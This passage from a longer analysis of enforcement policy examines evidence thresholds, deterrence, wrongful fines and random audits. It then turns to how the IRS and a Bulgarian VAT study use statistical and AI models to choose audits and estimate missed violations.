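Cheaper follow-up checks lower the case threshold, as the previous section showed, while cheaper coverage raises the sanction threshold. Both can happen because the thresholds apply to different decisions. Kaplow's *Multistage Adjudication* (2013) treats a legal case as a sequence that starts with a decision to drop the case or continue and ends with a fine. Continuing takes money and effort, but it produces more evidence, and the agency can still drop the case later. A lower case threshold brings more violators to the stage where strong evidence emerges, and the extra deterrence lets the agency require stronger evidence before it fines anyone.

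Suppose the agency in the worked example uses software to flag acts and checks only the flagged ones. While checks are expensive, it checks 60 percent of violators and 10 percent of compliant people. When checks become cheap, it lowers its case threshold and checks 90 percent of violators and 40 percent of compliant people. If each check produces fresh evidence with the same bell curves, the best sanction threshold for that evidence rises from 0.61 to 1.61. The minimum combined evidence from the flag and the check needed for a fine goes from just under 3 times as likely to come from a violator as from a compliant person to nearly 8 times. A compliant person becomes four times as likely to be checked, but their risk of a wrongful fine falls from 2.7 to 2.1 percent. If the agency had left the sanction threshold at 0.61, that risk would have risen to 10.8 percent.

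This result depends on the check producing new evidence. If an auditor only confirms the database mismatch that raised the flag, the agency is counting the same evidence twice. A lower threshold for opening cases then leads to fines in weak cases.

### Free enforcement, wrongful fines and better evidence

Even if enforcement were free, an agency should stop short of full deterrence. At full coverage in the example, a violator expects to pay $568 for $600 of harm, so some people still commit violations that do more harm than good. Deterring the last of these would gain almost nothing, since a violation worth $599 to the violator does only $1 of net harm. Lowering the threshold to deter it would also deter lawful acts worth about $34 each. In Kaplow's versions for investigations and audits, the agency pays for each case, so deterring a violation also saves money, and the best policy may go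 beyond full deterrence.

Raising the threshold can also increase the number of wrongful fines. Suppose 1,000 traders could each earn $50 from a lawful sideline that carries a 6 percent risk of a wrongful $1,000 fine. The expected fine is $60, so nobody takes up the sideline and the agency fines no one. If the agency requires stronger evidence and the risk falls to 4 percent, all 1,000 take it up and the agency wrongly fines 40 of them. Society is better off by $50,000, but an agency that judged itself by its wrongful fines would think it had done harm. The example is extreme because all the traders earn the same amount. Kaplow expects the effect to be more common where complaints or accidents trigger investigations, because weaker deterrence then leads to more violations, more investigations and more innocent suspects.

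Better evidence can raise or lower the best threshold, depending on the circumstances. Kaplow points out that how the threshold should change is an unclear question, since a given score means something different on a better test. Measuring evidence by its likelihood ratio avoids this problem. Suppose that the mean score of violators rises from 2 to 3. At 50 percent coverage, the ratio needed for a fine falls from 1.4 to 1.1. Fines still deter too little at that coverage, and the better test lets the agency fine more violators with little extra risk to compliant people. At full coverage, the ratio rises from 5.2 to about 42. Fining the highest-scoring 60 percent of violators is then enough to bring the expected fine close to $600, and hardly any compliant people score that high.

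### Deterrence lowers the base rate

When enforcement deters people, violations make up a smaller share of the cases an agency sees. In the example, violations are 11 percent of acts at 50 percent coverage, 8 percent at full coverage with the better threshold, and under 5 percent at full coverage with the old threshold. If the agency doubles coverage but keeps the old threshold, the share of its fines that are correct falls from 46 to 24 percent, even though the test is as accurate as before.

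The hit rate of checks falls for the same reason. If the authority in the first section halved the violations among its 10,000 returns, its hit rate would drop from 22 to 12 percent. A manager who saw only the hit rate might think the software had got worse.

If behaviour were fixed, as the previous section assumed, the agency should raise its cut-off score when violations become rarer. To keep opening cases only when the chance of a violation is at least 20 percent, it would have to raise the cut-off from 1.78 to 2.14. It would then catch fewer violators, and violations would rise again once people noticed. An agency that adjusts its cut-off to each year's base rate may therefore keep reversing the drop in violations it has achieved. It can avoid this by adding the violations that a check prevents elsewhere to the value of finding one, and the lawful activity that checks discourage to the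 harm of a false alarm.

The share of correct fines is an equally poor measure of a whole system, as two extreme cases from Kaplow show. If deterrence were perfect and mistakes rare, the only fines would be wrongful, so the ratio of correct to wrongful fines would be zero. If everyone broke the rules and the agency punished at random, every fine would be correct and the ratio would be infinite.

All of this assumes that people know how likely they are to face a fine. Rizzolli and Saraceno also assume this and suggest that people learn the odds by watching past decisions. An agency that quietly doubles its coverage should therefore expect little extra deterrence at first. It will find more violations, but its high early hit rate won't reliably predict later rates.

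### High fines and rare detection

As noted in the first section, an agency can save money by halving the chance of punishment and doubling the fine. The expected punishment stays the same for both compliant people and violators, so nobody behaves differently. In Becker's model, repeating this step leads to the highest possible fine and very rare detection.

Kaplow adds a version in which the saving goes to innocent people instead of the agency. The agency raises both the fine and the sanction threshold, so that a violator expects to pay the same as before and a compliant person expects to pay less. In the example, half coverage with a $2,000 fine leads to the same behaviour as full coverage with a $1,000 fine, because only the product of coverage and the fine matters. The best threshold is 1.83 in both cases. The compliant person faces a 1.7 percent risk of losing $2,000 instead of a 3.4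 percent risk of losing $1,000.

If fines could rise without limit, an agency in this model would have little use for cheap detection. With half coverage and a $10,000 fine, the best threshold is about 3.2. Deterrence is nearly complete, and a compliant person has about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being wrongly fined. Some earlier models recommended low fines for minor offences when the same officers also look out for serious ones, as when police watch for both littering and mugging. Kaplow finds that chilling overturns this result too, because a high fine that requires very strong evidence harms innocent people less. He acknowledges that real legal systems use moderate fines and that his argument makes them harder to explain.

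One explanation is that people dislike risk. A compliant trader with $12,000, whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, would pay $35 to escape a 3.4 percent risk of a $1,000 fine. If the agency cut coverage to a tenth of its level and raised the fine to $10,000, the expected fine would be the same, but the trader would pay $72 to escape it. That weakens Becker's argument. It weakens Kaplow's less, because the higher fine comes with a much stricter threshold, which cuts the risk to 1 in 2,700. The same trader would pay only $8 to escape that risk.

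Limited wealth is a more serious obstacle to the $10,000 policy, under which the agency fines only about 6 percent of violators. A violator with $2,000 can't lose more than that, so the expected fine is $120 instead of the $600 that richer violators face, and the policy deters hardly anyone in that position. An agency that deals with many people of modest means therefore needs frequent detection.

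Hynes (2018), in *The Optimal Evidence Threshold*, questions the chilling argument. Kaplow treats a fine as a transfer, so when a compliant person gives up an activity worth $34 to avoid an expected fine of $34, society loses the value of the activity and gains nothing, because the state would have received the fine. If the punishment instead hurts the punished and benefits nobody, giving up the activity also avoids $34 of harm, so the net loss is zero. Hynes argues that even without chilling, moderate punishments can be best, because punishment affects defendants and third parties differently. The evidence threshold then balances how often wrongful punishment happens against how severe it is. Kaplow's account suits fines better, while Hynes's suits penalties such as a suspended licence or a destroyed cargo.

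### Should fines fall when detection becomes common?

Legislators who set a fine when detection was rare may have made it large to compensate. If a violation does $600 of harm and 6 percent of violators pay a fine, a $10,000 fine makes the expected payment equal the harm. If software raises that share to 60 percent, the expected payment rises to $6,000, ten times the harm, and there may also be far more wrongful fines.

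The agency could cut the fine or demand stronger evidence. In the worked example, the loss is $53,300 when coverage doubles and nothing else changes. If the agency keeps the evidence threshold at 1.19 and cuts the fine to the best level for that threshold, about $680, the loss falls to $18,000. If it keeps the fine at $1,000 and raises the threshold to 1.83, the loss falls to $3,400. Stronger evidence works better because it removes the doubtful cases, whereas a lower fine reduces what guilty and innocent people pay in the same proportion. But a statute often sets the standard of proof, and an agency that can't change it should reduce the fine.

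The example also leaves out repeat violations, which are another reason to reduce fines. Kaplow mentions that very high fines may be a problem if the agency can fine the same person for several acts, and cheap detection makes this common. Suppose a haulier files 20 late declarations a year and the fine for each is $1,000. If customs detects one in 20, the haulier pays about $1,000 a year. If a computer detects all of them, the haulier pays $20,000 for the same conduct. A legislature that never meant to charge that much for a year of lateness should lower the fine per declaration or cap the total.

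### When a check costs the innocent something

In Kaplow's model, only a wrongful fine harms an innocent person, so the agency could examine them every day without harming them. That assumption is reasonable when software reads a tax return the authority already holds, but not when the agency sends a letter, stops a truck or visits a farm.

Suppose each examination in the worked example costs the person $100, whether or not they complied. At 50 percent coverage, a compliant person expects to lose $59 to wrongful fines and $50 to checks, and people forgo 545 of the 5,000 lawful acts, compared with 295 when fines are the only loss. At full coverage with the stricter threshold, the expected loss is $34 from fines and $100 from checks, and people forgo 668 lawful acts. Wider coverage now deters more lawful acts, although it produces fewer wrongful fines. The total loss, including the burden on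 those who carry on, is $292,000 at half coverage and $513,000 at full coverage, compared with $180,000 with no enforcement.

In the example, a burden of about $10 per examination is enough to make half coverage better than full coverage. Full coverage saves $26,100 through better deterrence and fewer wrongful fines, but it requires about 2,600 more examinations. When benefits are evenly spread, the burden doesn't change the best sanction threshold, because it falls on people before the agency decides whom to fine.

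Targeting reduces the problem, but it also leaves less to gain from further checks. When the agency with flagging software checked 60 percent of violators and 10 percent of compliant people, its loss before counting any burden was only $3,100. Lowering the case threshold raised those shares to 90 and 40 percent, which cut the loss to $1,200 but added about 1,600 checks. A burden of just over a dollar per check would cancel that gain. When detection is cheap, it therefore makes sense to screen everyone, which innocent people may never notice, but to be much more cautious about letters and visits.

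Mungan includes this inconvenience in a model of preventive stops and finds that an agency that ignores it will divide its money badly between enforcement methods. If the only audit costs counted are the agency's own, deterring a lawful act can even look like a gain. In Kaplow's audit model, each lawful act adds to the number of audits. If an audit costs the agency $40 and it audits everyone, a trader who gives up a lawful activity worth $34 appears as a net saving of $6.

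Chilling also depends on how the risk of a wrongful fine is spread. In the example at half coverage, wrongful fines cost society $8,700 in lost lawful activity when all 5,000 compliant people face the same risk. If half of them face twice the risk and the others face none, the agency examines as many people as before, but the cost doubles to $17,400. Those at risk now give up activities worth up to $118 each instead of $59. Kaplow compares this to a tax, which does more damage at a high rate on a few people than at a low rate on many. A risk score that keeps selecting the same lawful trades can concentrate the risk this way.

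## How can an agency know how many violations it misses?

The earlier examples could list missed violations because they began with a known number of violators, which a real agency does not have. In the first example, the tax authority learns which of the 1,940 returns it checks contain violations, but it learns nothing about the other 8,060, which could contain 80 violations or 800. The authority can count its false alarms if its checks are accurate, but it cannot count its missed violations, so it cannot calculate the ratio between them.

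### A good hit rate over a blind spot

Suppose a tax authority oversees 100,000 taxpayers. Of the 10,000 who are cash traders, 2,000 break the rules, and of the other 90,000, 6,000 do. The authority has only ever audited cash traders. It trains a model on those audits, and the model gives its highest scores to returns that resemble those of the traders who were caught. The authority checks the 1,500 highest-scoring returns, all from cash traders, and finds 1,200 violations. Its hit rate is 80 percent, but it has caught only 15 percent of the 8,000 violators. Of the 6,800 it missed, 6,000 are in the group it has never audited.

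The authority could not see this in its own records. If it tests the model on old audits, the test also covers only cash traders, among whom the model catches 60 percent of violators. This year's checks then become next year's training data, so the gap persists, and collecting more audits of the same kind would not close it.

The authority can estimate how many violations it misses by checking some of the other 90,000 people at random. In a random sample of 500, it should find about 33 violations, or 6.7 percent. Allowing for chance, it could conclude that roughly 4,000 to 8,000 people in the group break the rules. Customs services similarly learn about missed violations by opening some containers that no rule has flagged.

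### The IRS's random audits

The IRS has estimated noncompliance since tax year 2001 through its National Research Program. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) explains that staff traditionally sorted returns into groups by reported income, self-employment and the tax credits people claimed, then drew returns at random from each group. Examiners go through these returns almost line by line, while an ordinary audit concentrates on a few issues. Some groups are over-represented in the sample, so the IRS weights each audited return by the number of returns it represents. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that weighting lowered the average adjustment in the 2014 sample from $5,024 to $1,218 per return.

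The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. The estimate for 2014 to 2016 was $496 billion a year. The audits also show that people misreport about 1 percent of income when employers or others report most of it to the IRS, and about 55 percent when there is little or no such reporting. The IRS also uses only the random audits to fit the formula that scores returns for ordinary audits. This avoids the blind spot in the example, because the training data cover every kind of taxpayer.

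Even a random audit measures only the violations the examiner finds. To correct for this, the IRS compares examiners who have each audited at least 15 returns with the same type of income, and estimates what the best examiner would have found on all those returns. The correction raises the estimate of tax that individuals underreport from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, which implies that examiners miss nearly half of the underreported tax even in a full audit. The correction may be too small, because some schemes fool every examiner, or too large, because some examiners find violations that aren't there. In a pilot, the IRS gave returns with incomes above $30 million both to its usual examiners and to specialists in very wealthy taxpayers, and the specialists generally identified different potential problems.

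The programme has also shrunk. The IRS drew about 45,000 returns for 2001, 14,200 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021. For 2021 it used AI models to help select the returns. It drew 1,500 at random from groups based partly on the models' scores, and chose the other 2,500 because the models predicted a large change in tax. Those 2,500 provide little information about people the models classify as compliant. If the groups are equally well designed, an estimate from 1,500 random audits has about three times the sampling error of one from 14,200. IRS officials told GAO that they were exploring ways to add data from ordinary audits. This would bring back the selection problem unless they can correct for how the agency chose those audits.

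With fewer staff and fewer audits, the IRS will also have less data from ordinary audits to train or adjust its models, according to GovExec's (2026) summary of a later GAO report. The next tax gap figure is late, as Bell's *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (2026) reports. The latest figure is still an estimate of $606 billion for 2022, after late payments and enforcement, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026). For 2020 and 2021, the IRS had projected the gap by assuming that people still complied at the rates of 2014 to 2016. Such a projection cannot show whether new software or staff cuts have changed how many violations the agency misses. Simulation is another option, but its estimates are imprecise. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) simulates both detected and undetected fraud and estimates the annual loss at between $116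 billion and $304 billion.

### Choosing audits for revenue and for knowledge

An agency with few auditors has to decide how many checks to use for learning. Henderson and colleagues, a team from universities and the IRS, treat this as a version of the "bandit" problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each pull both earns money and provides information, and a gambler who always pulls the machine that looks best may never discover a better one. In the tax version, each return is a machine and the payout is the extra tax that an audit finds. The agency must also estimate the average underpayment across all returns each year, including those it did not audit.

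The simulation used the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results were already known. In each simulated year, the selection program receives 500 items of information from each of more than 10,000 returns, with the audit results hidden, and picks 600 returns to audit. The results arrive a year late, so the choices for 2008 are based on the audits of 2006, and in the first two years the program picks at random. Once a year's results are in, the program estimates that year's average underpayment, adds the results to its training data and refits its model. The simulation ran each method 20 times on different subsets of the returns.

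Auditing the 600 returns with the largest predicted underpayments brings in the most money, but those returns are a poor basis for estimating underpayment on the rest. One compromise is to make a fixed share of the audits random. The researchers propose another, called adaptive bin sampling, which sorts returns into bins by predicted underpayment and makes audits more likely in the riskier bins. The agency picks returns at random within each bin, so it knows each return's chance of selection and can correct its estimates for the differences.

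Suppose an agency audits 100 of 1,000 high-risk returns and finds $500,000 in underpaid tax, and audits 90 of 9,000 low-risk returns and finds $18,000. Each high-risk audit represents 10 returns and each low-risk audit represents 100, so the estimated total is $5 million plus $1.8 million, or $6.8 million. Applying the plain average of the 190 audits to all 10,000 returns would give $27 million. The weighted estimate is correct on average even if the risk scores are poor, but it can be unstable. If the low-risk audits had found one more underpayment of $20,000, the estimate would rise by $2 million.

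In the results below, an audit counts as no-change if it finds less than $200. Bias is how far the average estimate across runs is from the true figure, and spread is the standard deviation of the estimates across runs. Both are given as percentages of the true figure.

| Method | Extra tax found | No-change audits | Bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All audits random | $12.7m | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
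| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Part random, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Part random, estimate from the random part | $41.3m | 38.3% | 4.3% | 37.4% |
| Adaptive bins, set for revenue | $41.5m | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Adaptive bins, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5m | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |

All the targeted methods found more than three times as much tax as random audits, and the differences among them could be due to chance. Henderson and colleagues prefer adaptive bins because the estimate is unbiased, although its error in any one year is still large. When bias and spread are combined, the typical error is about 25 to 31 percent for adaptive bins, 19 percent for the highest predictions alone and 10 percent for the part-random method that relies on the model.

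There is still a good case for an unbiased estimate, because an error that always goes in the same direction doesn't average out over the years. The researchers could measure the model's bias only because they had the true answers, which an agency lacks. But an agency using adaptive bins can calculate the uncertainty of its estimate from its own sample. If an agency accepts some bias, the cheapest improvement is to make about a tenth of its audits random. In the simulation, this cut the bias from 16.4 to 6.1 percent and reduced revenue by about 5 percent.

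The simulation's design favored the method that used only the highest predictions. The tax returns came from a random sample of taxpayers, and each run began with 1,200 random audits, so the model never had to learn from cash traders alone. The researchers warn that the method may explore too little in a larger population.

The simulation's main omission is deterrence, because it uses historical returns that stay the same whichever method the program uses. If an agency stopped auditing a group that yields little tax, people in it might notice and start to cheat, but the simulation would show only the gain from moving the audits elsewhere. The researchers left deterrence out because there is little evidence on what taxpayers know about their chances of an audit, and studies disagree about how audits affect compliance. They note that deterrence needs some unpredictability, which adaptive bins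 can provide by giving every return some chance of selection. Their measure of success also excludes the cost of audits to the agency and to taxpayers.

### When violators study the rule

Violators may also learn what the agency looks for and change their reports, much as some polluters time their releases to avoid satellites. *Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement* (Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos, 2026) models a tax authority that decides whom to audit partly from facts that firms report about themselves, such as what kind of expenses they have. The authority can run an expensive profit audit, which establishes a firm's true profit, or a cheap data check, which compares the reported facts with other records and leads to a profit audit if they don't match. Firms know the rules before they report.

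With only one kind of firm, the best policy is to audit only reports below a cutoff, because evaders understate their profit. If a firm that is caught pays twice the tax it evaded, a one-in-two chance of an audit removes the gain from cheating. The authority cannot afford to audit half of all reports, so it audits a random half of those below the cutoff. Firms that earn less than the cutoff then report truthfully, and firms that earn more report exactly the cutoff, the lowest figure that escapes an audit.

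Suppose the authority sets the cutoff at $100,000 for firms with ordinary expenses and $40,000 for firms with research expenses. An ordinary firm that earned $90,000 can claim research expenses, report a profit of $40,000, and avoid an audit. At a 25 percent tax rate, it saves $12,500. The authority can prevent this with data checks on firms that claim research expenses, but the checks have to cover reports from $40,000 up to $100,000. If they covered only reports of $40,000, the firm could report $41,000 instead. Checks above $100,000 are unnecessary because an ordinary firm can report $100,000 without an audit anyway.

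Every report below the highest cutoff, which Hämäläinen and colleagues call the global verification frontier, must therefore be subject to one kind of check or the other, with a probability high enough to deter cheating. Data checks can become expensive because every research firm that earns more than $40,000 reports exactly $40,000, and any of them could be checked.

In this model, no check finds a violation. Firms that could face a profit audit report truthfully, and so do firms that could face a data check, at least about the facts it covers. Only firms that earn more than their cutoff evade, and the agency never audits their profits. An agency that judged its data checks by their hit rate would abolish them, and ordinary firms would then start claiming research expenses.

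The paper also gives a numerical example with three classes of firm, a 25 percent tax, and data checks that cost 3 percent as much as profit audits. Profits and tax gaps are in arbitrary units, so only their relative sizes matter.

| How the authority uses reported data | Cutoffs for the three classes | Tax gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.290, 0.290, 0.290 | 0.151 |
| Uses them, and firms always report them truthfully | 0.144, 0.290, 0.585 | 0.140 |
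| Uses them and checks them | 0.146, 0.386, 0.386 | 0.148 |
| Uses them without checks, and firms misreport | 0.144 for every firm | 0.186 |

Using the data without checking them leaves a tax gap 23 percent larger than ignoring them does. Every firm claims to belong to the class with the lowest cutoff, so the authority audits far fewer reports than it planned and spends only about a quarter of its budget. If it noticed the unspent money, it could raise that cutoff until the budget ran out, which would bring back the result in the first row. The larger gap therefore lasts as long as the authority keeps trusting the data.

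Checking the data preserves only a third of the benefit that truthful data would bring. If data checks cost 2 percent as much as profit audits, the authority keeps just over half of the benefit. If they cost more than about 5.7 percent as much, it does best to ignore the data. Cheaper automated checks let an agency use information it could not otherwise trust. Hämäläinen and colleagues give the example of the IRS using AI to find personal flights that taxpayers claim as business travel.

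These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for a real tax authority. With other plausible settings for tax penalties, budgets and profits, 9 to 57 percent of the benefit remains. The assumption that firms know the cutoffs is also strong, since the IRS has historically kept details of its selection methods secret. Tax advisers with many clients could still learn something about those methods by seeing who gets audited.

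Under the model, an agency might also spot missed violations without opening a case. Reported profits should cluster at the audit cutoffs, but the facts that determine a firm's class, such as its size, should not. If many firms report a size just below the level that brings closer monitoring, the agency is probably not checking size well enough. The agency can't tell from clustering how much tax is missing, though, and some firms may really have stayed small to avoid the monitoring, so it still has to check some of these firms.

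### Are random checks worth the burden?

Random checks fall on people the agency has no specific reason to suspect. Henderson and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lawsky, who criticized random audits for burdening compliant taxpayers and for not targeting areas of known non-compliance. In their data, 47 to 56 percent of each year's random audits led to no change, or about 7,000 audits in a typical year. At the earlier estimate of $3,198 per in-person audit, these cost taxpayers about $22 million a year. The real burden is probably higher, because random audits are unusually thorough. A no-change audit can also make people less willing to comply later.

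An agency can build random checks into its regular audits instead of running a separate programme. Adaptive bin sampling, for example, uses the same audits to collect tax and to estimate how much goes unpaid, and its audits end without a change no more often than those of most other targeted methods. Without some random selection, the agency has no sound way to estimate its missed violations, so it can't know whether its threshold is too high or too low, or whether a new model has reduced evasion or only moved it elsewhere.

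This argument depends on the agency using the results. GAO found that the IRS's plan for spending tens of billions of dollars in new funding was not clearly linked to its tax gap data and did not address sole proprietors, who account for the largest share of the tax that individuals underreport. If the results don't affect where an agency looks, the burden on the people it checked is hard to justify.

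Cheaper checks strengthen the case for random sampling, but they also make the burden on compliant people a larger share of its cost. At the earlier values of $1,000 for a violation and $200 for the burden on a compliant person, the 500 random checks in the first example impose $93,000 in burden and recover $33,000. If each check costs the agency $400, staff time adds $200,000. If AI cuts the cost of a check to $40, staff time falls to $20,000, but the burden stays the same.

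The agency could reduce the burden by checking the sample against bank or payment records without contacting anyone. Those checks would miss whatever the records omit, such as cash income, so they would understate violations where the agency already knows least. As a practical compromise, the agency could check records for a large random sample, fully audit a small random part of it, and use the difference between the two results in the audited cases to correct the estimate for the whole sample.

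## What has happened in tax audit selection?

The IRS opens most audits because a return looks likely to contain an error, but it also audits some returns at random to estimate what it misses. It has scored returns by computer since 1969 and has recently added machine-learning models. Its experience is a good test of the value of better screening when few people are available to follow up.

### How the IRS chooses returns

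The established score for selecting individual returns is the Discriminant Index Function (DIF), a formula that the IRS fits to its random audits. Returns score high if they resemble those in which examiners found errors. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general who audits the IRS, describes how DIF is used alongside newer tools. In fiscal year 2023, about 29 percent of the field audits that the small business and self-employed division closed came from DIF. Other audits begin with fixed rules that flag inconsistent returns, or with tips, as Black, Elzayn and colleagues explain in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022).

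Third-party matching, like the comparison that flagged the plumber's card payments in the first section, is separate from auditing. If the amounts disagree, the IRS can propose more tax in an automated notice without opening an audit, so the audit figures below exclude these notices.

Employees used to decide by hand which entries to question on the returns DIF picked, and different employees reached different results on the same returns. A machine-learning model now does this for individual returns. It learns how entries usually relate to each other from all the returns filed for the year, then compares the reported amount on each line with the amount it expects. The examiner receives the model's top three issues and can ignore them or add others. The IRS tested the model against manual review in a controlled trial. The agency estimates that moving 14 reviewers to audit work could bring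 in about $26 million a year in additional tax.

This model looks for unusual entries and does not learn from past audits. Suppose a plumber with $60,000 of sales reports $25,000 of vehicle costs, and the model predicts $9,000 based on similar returns. The model marks the gap as a risk, but it has no data on whether such gaps usually turn out to be errors. The plumber may work in a remote area. Because the model doesn't depend on past audits, it can pick up schemes that no auditor has seen, which avoids the blind spot described in the previous section. However, it cannot separate unusual but lawful returns from unlawful ones.

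The IRS uses similar models for corporations with assets of $10 million to $250 million and for very large partnerships. It has also piloted one that would choose both which individuals to audit and which entries to question.

### Have the new models reduced no-change audits?

In 2023 the IRS said that AI would help it avoid needless audits that end with no change to the return. The first published results are for audits of large partnerships, which pay no income tax but pass their profits and losses to their partners. According to TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026), an AI model analyzed 282,884 partnership returns for tax year 2021 and identified 1,617 of the largest for consideration. The IRS took 150 of these for closer review, chose 78 to audit and added four more because of related transactions. By the end of 2025 it had closed 36 of the 82 audits, 33 of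 them (92 percent) with no change.

That figure will probably fall, because audits that find nothing tend to close sooner. But even if every remaining case leads to an adjustment, 40 percent of the 82 audits will have ended without one. Of all partnership audits for the same tax year, 47 percent ended without an adjustment, so the new method can at best do slightly better than average.

| How the IRS chose the returns | Audits that ended without a change |
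|---|---|
| Individuals, at random, 2006 to 2014 | 47 to 56% |
| Corporations, older scoring formula, fiscal years 2015 to 2018 | Nearly 50% |
| All partnerships, tax year 2021 | 47% |
| Very large partnerships, AI model and specialists, tax year 2021 | 92% of the 36 closed so far |
| Mid-sized corporations, AI model | The IRS has no specific figures |
| Individuals, pilot AI model | Higher than with existing selection |

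These groups differ too much to rank the methods, but none of the figures shows that AI has reduced false alarms. TIGTA concluded in 2025 that the IRS could not readily demonstrate that its models were improving its audits. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that a later inspection of five AI uses found only one with any documents about testing.

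A no-change audit is not always a false alarm. Large partnerships can have many tiers and hundreds of thousands of partners, and examiners struggle to trace a transaction through them. Some of the 33 may have committed violations that examiners could not prove. Others may have been lawful but unusual, the kind of partnership that a model searching for anomalies would be expected to select.

A low hit rate also does not prove that the audits were a mistake. TIGTA cites a study in which audits of complex partnerships returned $20 for every dollar spent. Suppose such an audit costs the IRS and the partnership $300,000 each, and a violation is worth $10 million. The case threshold is then about 6 percent, so a method that found violations in 8 percent of its cases could be worth using.

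### More models, fewer auditors

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. Part of the increase comes from better counting, since 43 uses had begun before August 2022 but joined the list only later. Of the 126, 77 were still in development. The IRS had 43 uses for tax compliance and fraud, of which 18 were running. Cohn's *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (2026) reports that the agency had hundreds of AI uses by September 2026.

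Over the same period the IRS lost many of the staff who act on the results. It opened 205,000 audits in fiscal year 2025, down from 335,000 the year before, according to official figures that Money reports. The unit that examines partnerships lost more than 20 percent of its staff in 2025, and the research office lost 63 employees who had supported AI work. One official told GAO that the IRS might not deploy a model for ranking returns because the programme might no longer have staff to do the audits.

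Staff shortages can even limit the screening. The IRS ran its large-partnership model only once for tax year 2021 to give employees time to review the results, so the model never analyzed 2,204 returns that arrived after February 2023. TIGTA warned that this could let some partnerships escape a layer of review because of when their tax year ends.

A letter campaign ran into the same limit. In October 2023 the IRS wrote to 483 partnerships whose balance sheets contained a discrepancy, a type of error that a fixed rule can find. It accepted 138 explanations and rejected 182, and 163 partnerships did not reply. Two agents were supposed to review each reply at the same time, but because the IRS was short of staff, they reviewed it one after the other. The IRS generally has three years from filing to examine a return and usually won't start an audit with less than a year left. In April 2024 it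 decided not to audit any of the partnerships over the letters, including the 345 that had given no acceptable answer. Some partnerships had spent time and money replying to an inquiry that the agency then abandoned.

The letters were still a useful, cheap check because they settled 29 percent of the cases without an audit. But an agency that sends letters should know how many unanswered ones it can follow up, because recipients may otherwise learn that they can safely ignore them.

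### What would an agent that builds cases change?

The IRS is piloting an AI agent for this part of the process in possible fraud cases. Jim Clifford, an IRS director, told FedScoop in November 2026 that it would organize correspondence, read and summarize the pages a taxpayer sends, and "build a case" for an employee to decide. He gave no deployment date, but the IRS plans to extend the tool to other areas if it succeeds.

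Suppose a team has 150,000 hours a year, and each case takes three hours of sorting and reading and two hours of judgement. The team can close 30,000 cases, or 75,000 if the agent does all the sorting and reading. Suppose also that 60 percent of the first 30,000 cases involve fraud, but only 40 percent of the next 45,000, because the team starts with the strongest flags. With the agent, the team examines twice as many frauds (36,000 instead of 18,000) but more than three times as many honest people (39,000 instead of 12,000).

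If the agent misses a decisive document in 2 percent of the honest cases, wrongful decisions rise from 240 to 780 a year, even though it misses such documents no more often than the employees did. The error rate would have to fall to about 0.6 percent to keep wrongful decisions at 240. The added capacity therefore justifies opening more cases only if the agency also handles each one more accurately, which may be possible with some of the hours saved.

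The accuracy of the agent's summaries matters because the employee may see little else. Contestability describes a hypothetical woman who proves her new address with a lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer. The summary says only that she provided address documents, and the employee, working through a queue, keeps the hold on her return. She cannot tell which pages the employee saw. It is unclear from FedScoop's account whether employees would receive the original pages.

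The agent could also reduce the burden on compliant taxpayers. Some audits take place before the IRS pays a refund, which low-income taxpayers may need for rent or car repairs. If the agent reads their replies in a day instead of several weeks, they get their refunds sooner, though how much sooner depends on how quickly an employee then makes the decision.

Clifford also said the IRS is 99 percent accurate in stopping attempted identity-theft refund fraud. If that means the IRS stops 99 percent of fraudulent claims, the figure does not measure how many honest claims it delays.

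### Does a model choose better cases than an agency?

A study of value added tax (VAT) in Bulgaria compares a model with a tax agency's own audit selection. Businesses charge VAT on their sales and deduct the VAT they paid on purchases, while exports carry no VAT. In one common fraud, a trader imports goods free of VAT, sells them with VAT added and disappears without paying that VAT to the state. A business further along the chain exports the goods and claims a refund of the VAT it paid on them. The state can rarely recover the money once it has paid the refund, so early detection is valuable.

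*Detecting anomalies in heterogeneous population-scale VAT networks* (Alexopoulos, Dellaportas and colleagues, 2021) uses records on all 312,762 registered taxpayers. Its model first estimates each taxpayer's risk from features such as size, sector, labour costs and dealings with traders already classed as high-risk. It then revises the estimates based on who trades with whom, because the fraud it targets usually takes a group. The researchers trained the model on data up to November 2017 and used it to predict which taxpayers would be on the tax agency's high-risk list in December. The calculation took almost three hours on a laptop.

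The agency's rules prioritize 15,000 returns a month. Further criteria reduce these to 500, and audits then identify about 100 taxpayers as part of a fraud. The next table shows how many of the taxpayers who first joined the agency's high-risk list in December were on the model's list.

| Taxpayers the model reports | New high-risk taxpayers among them | Hit rate among the added names |
|---|---|---|
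| 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 200 | 100 | 40% |
| 500 | Just over 120 | About 7% |
| 2,000 | Just over 140 | About 1% |

The researchers conclude that the agency could reduce its 500 cases to 200. The model's average hit rate over all 500 names is still about 24 percent, but the rate among the last 300 is low.

The two figures of 100 count different things, which weakens the comparison between the model and the agency. The agency's 100 are taxpayers whom audits tied to a fraud, while the model's 100 are taxpayers whom the agency added to a list of suspects. The agency bases that list on past fraud and operational knowledge, so the model may be learning whom officials suspect. Any fraudster the model flags but the agency overlooked counts as a false alarm. A fair test would audit some taxpayers that only the model selected and some that only the agency selected, and compare the results.

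### The likeliest error and the largest error

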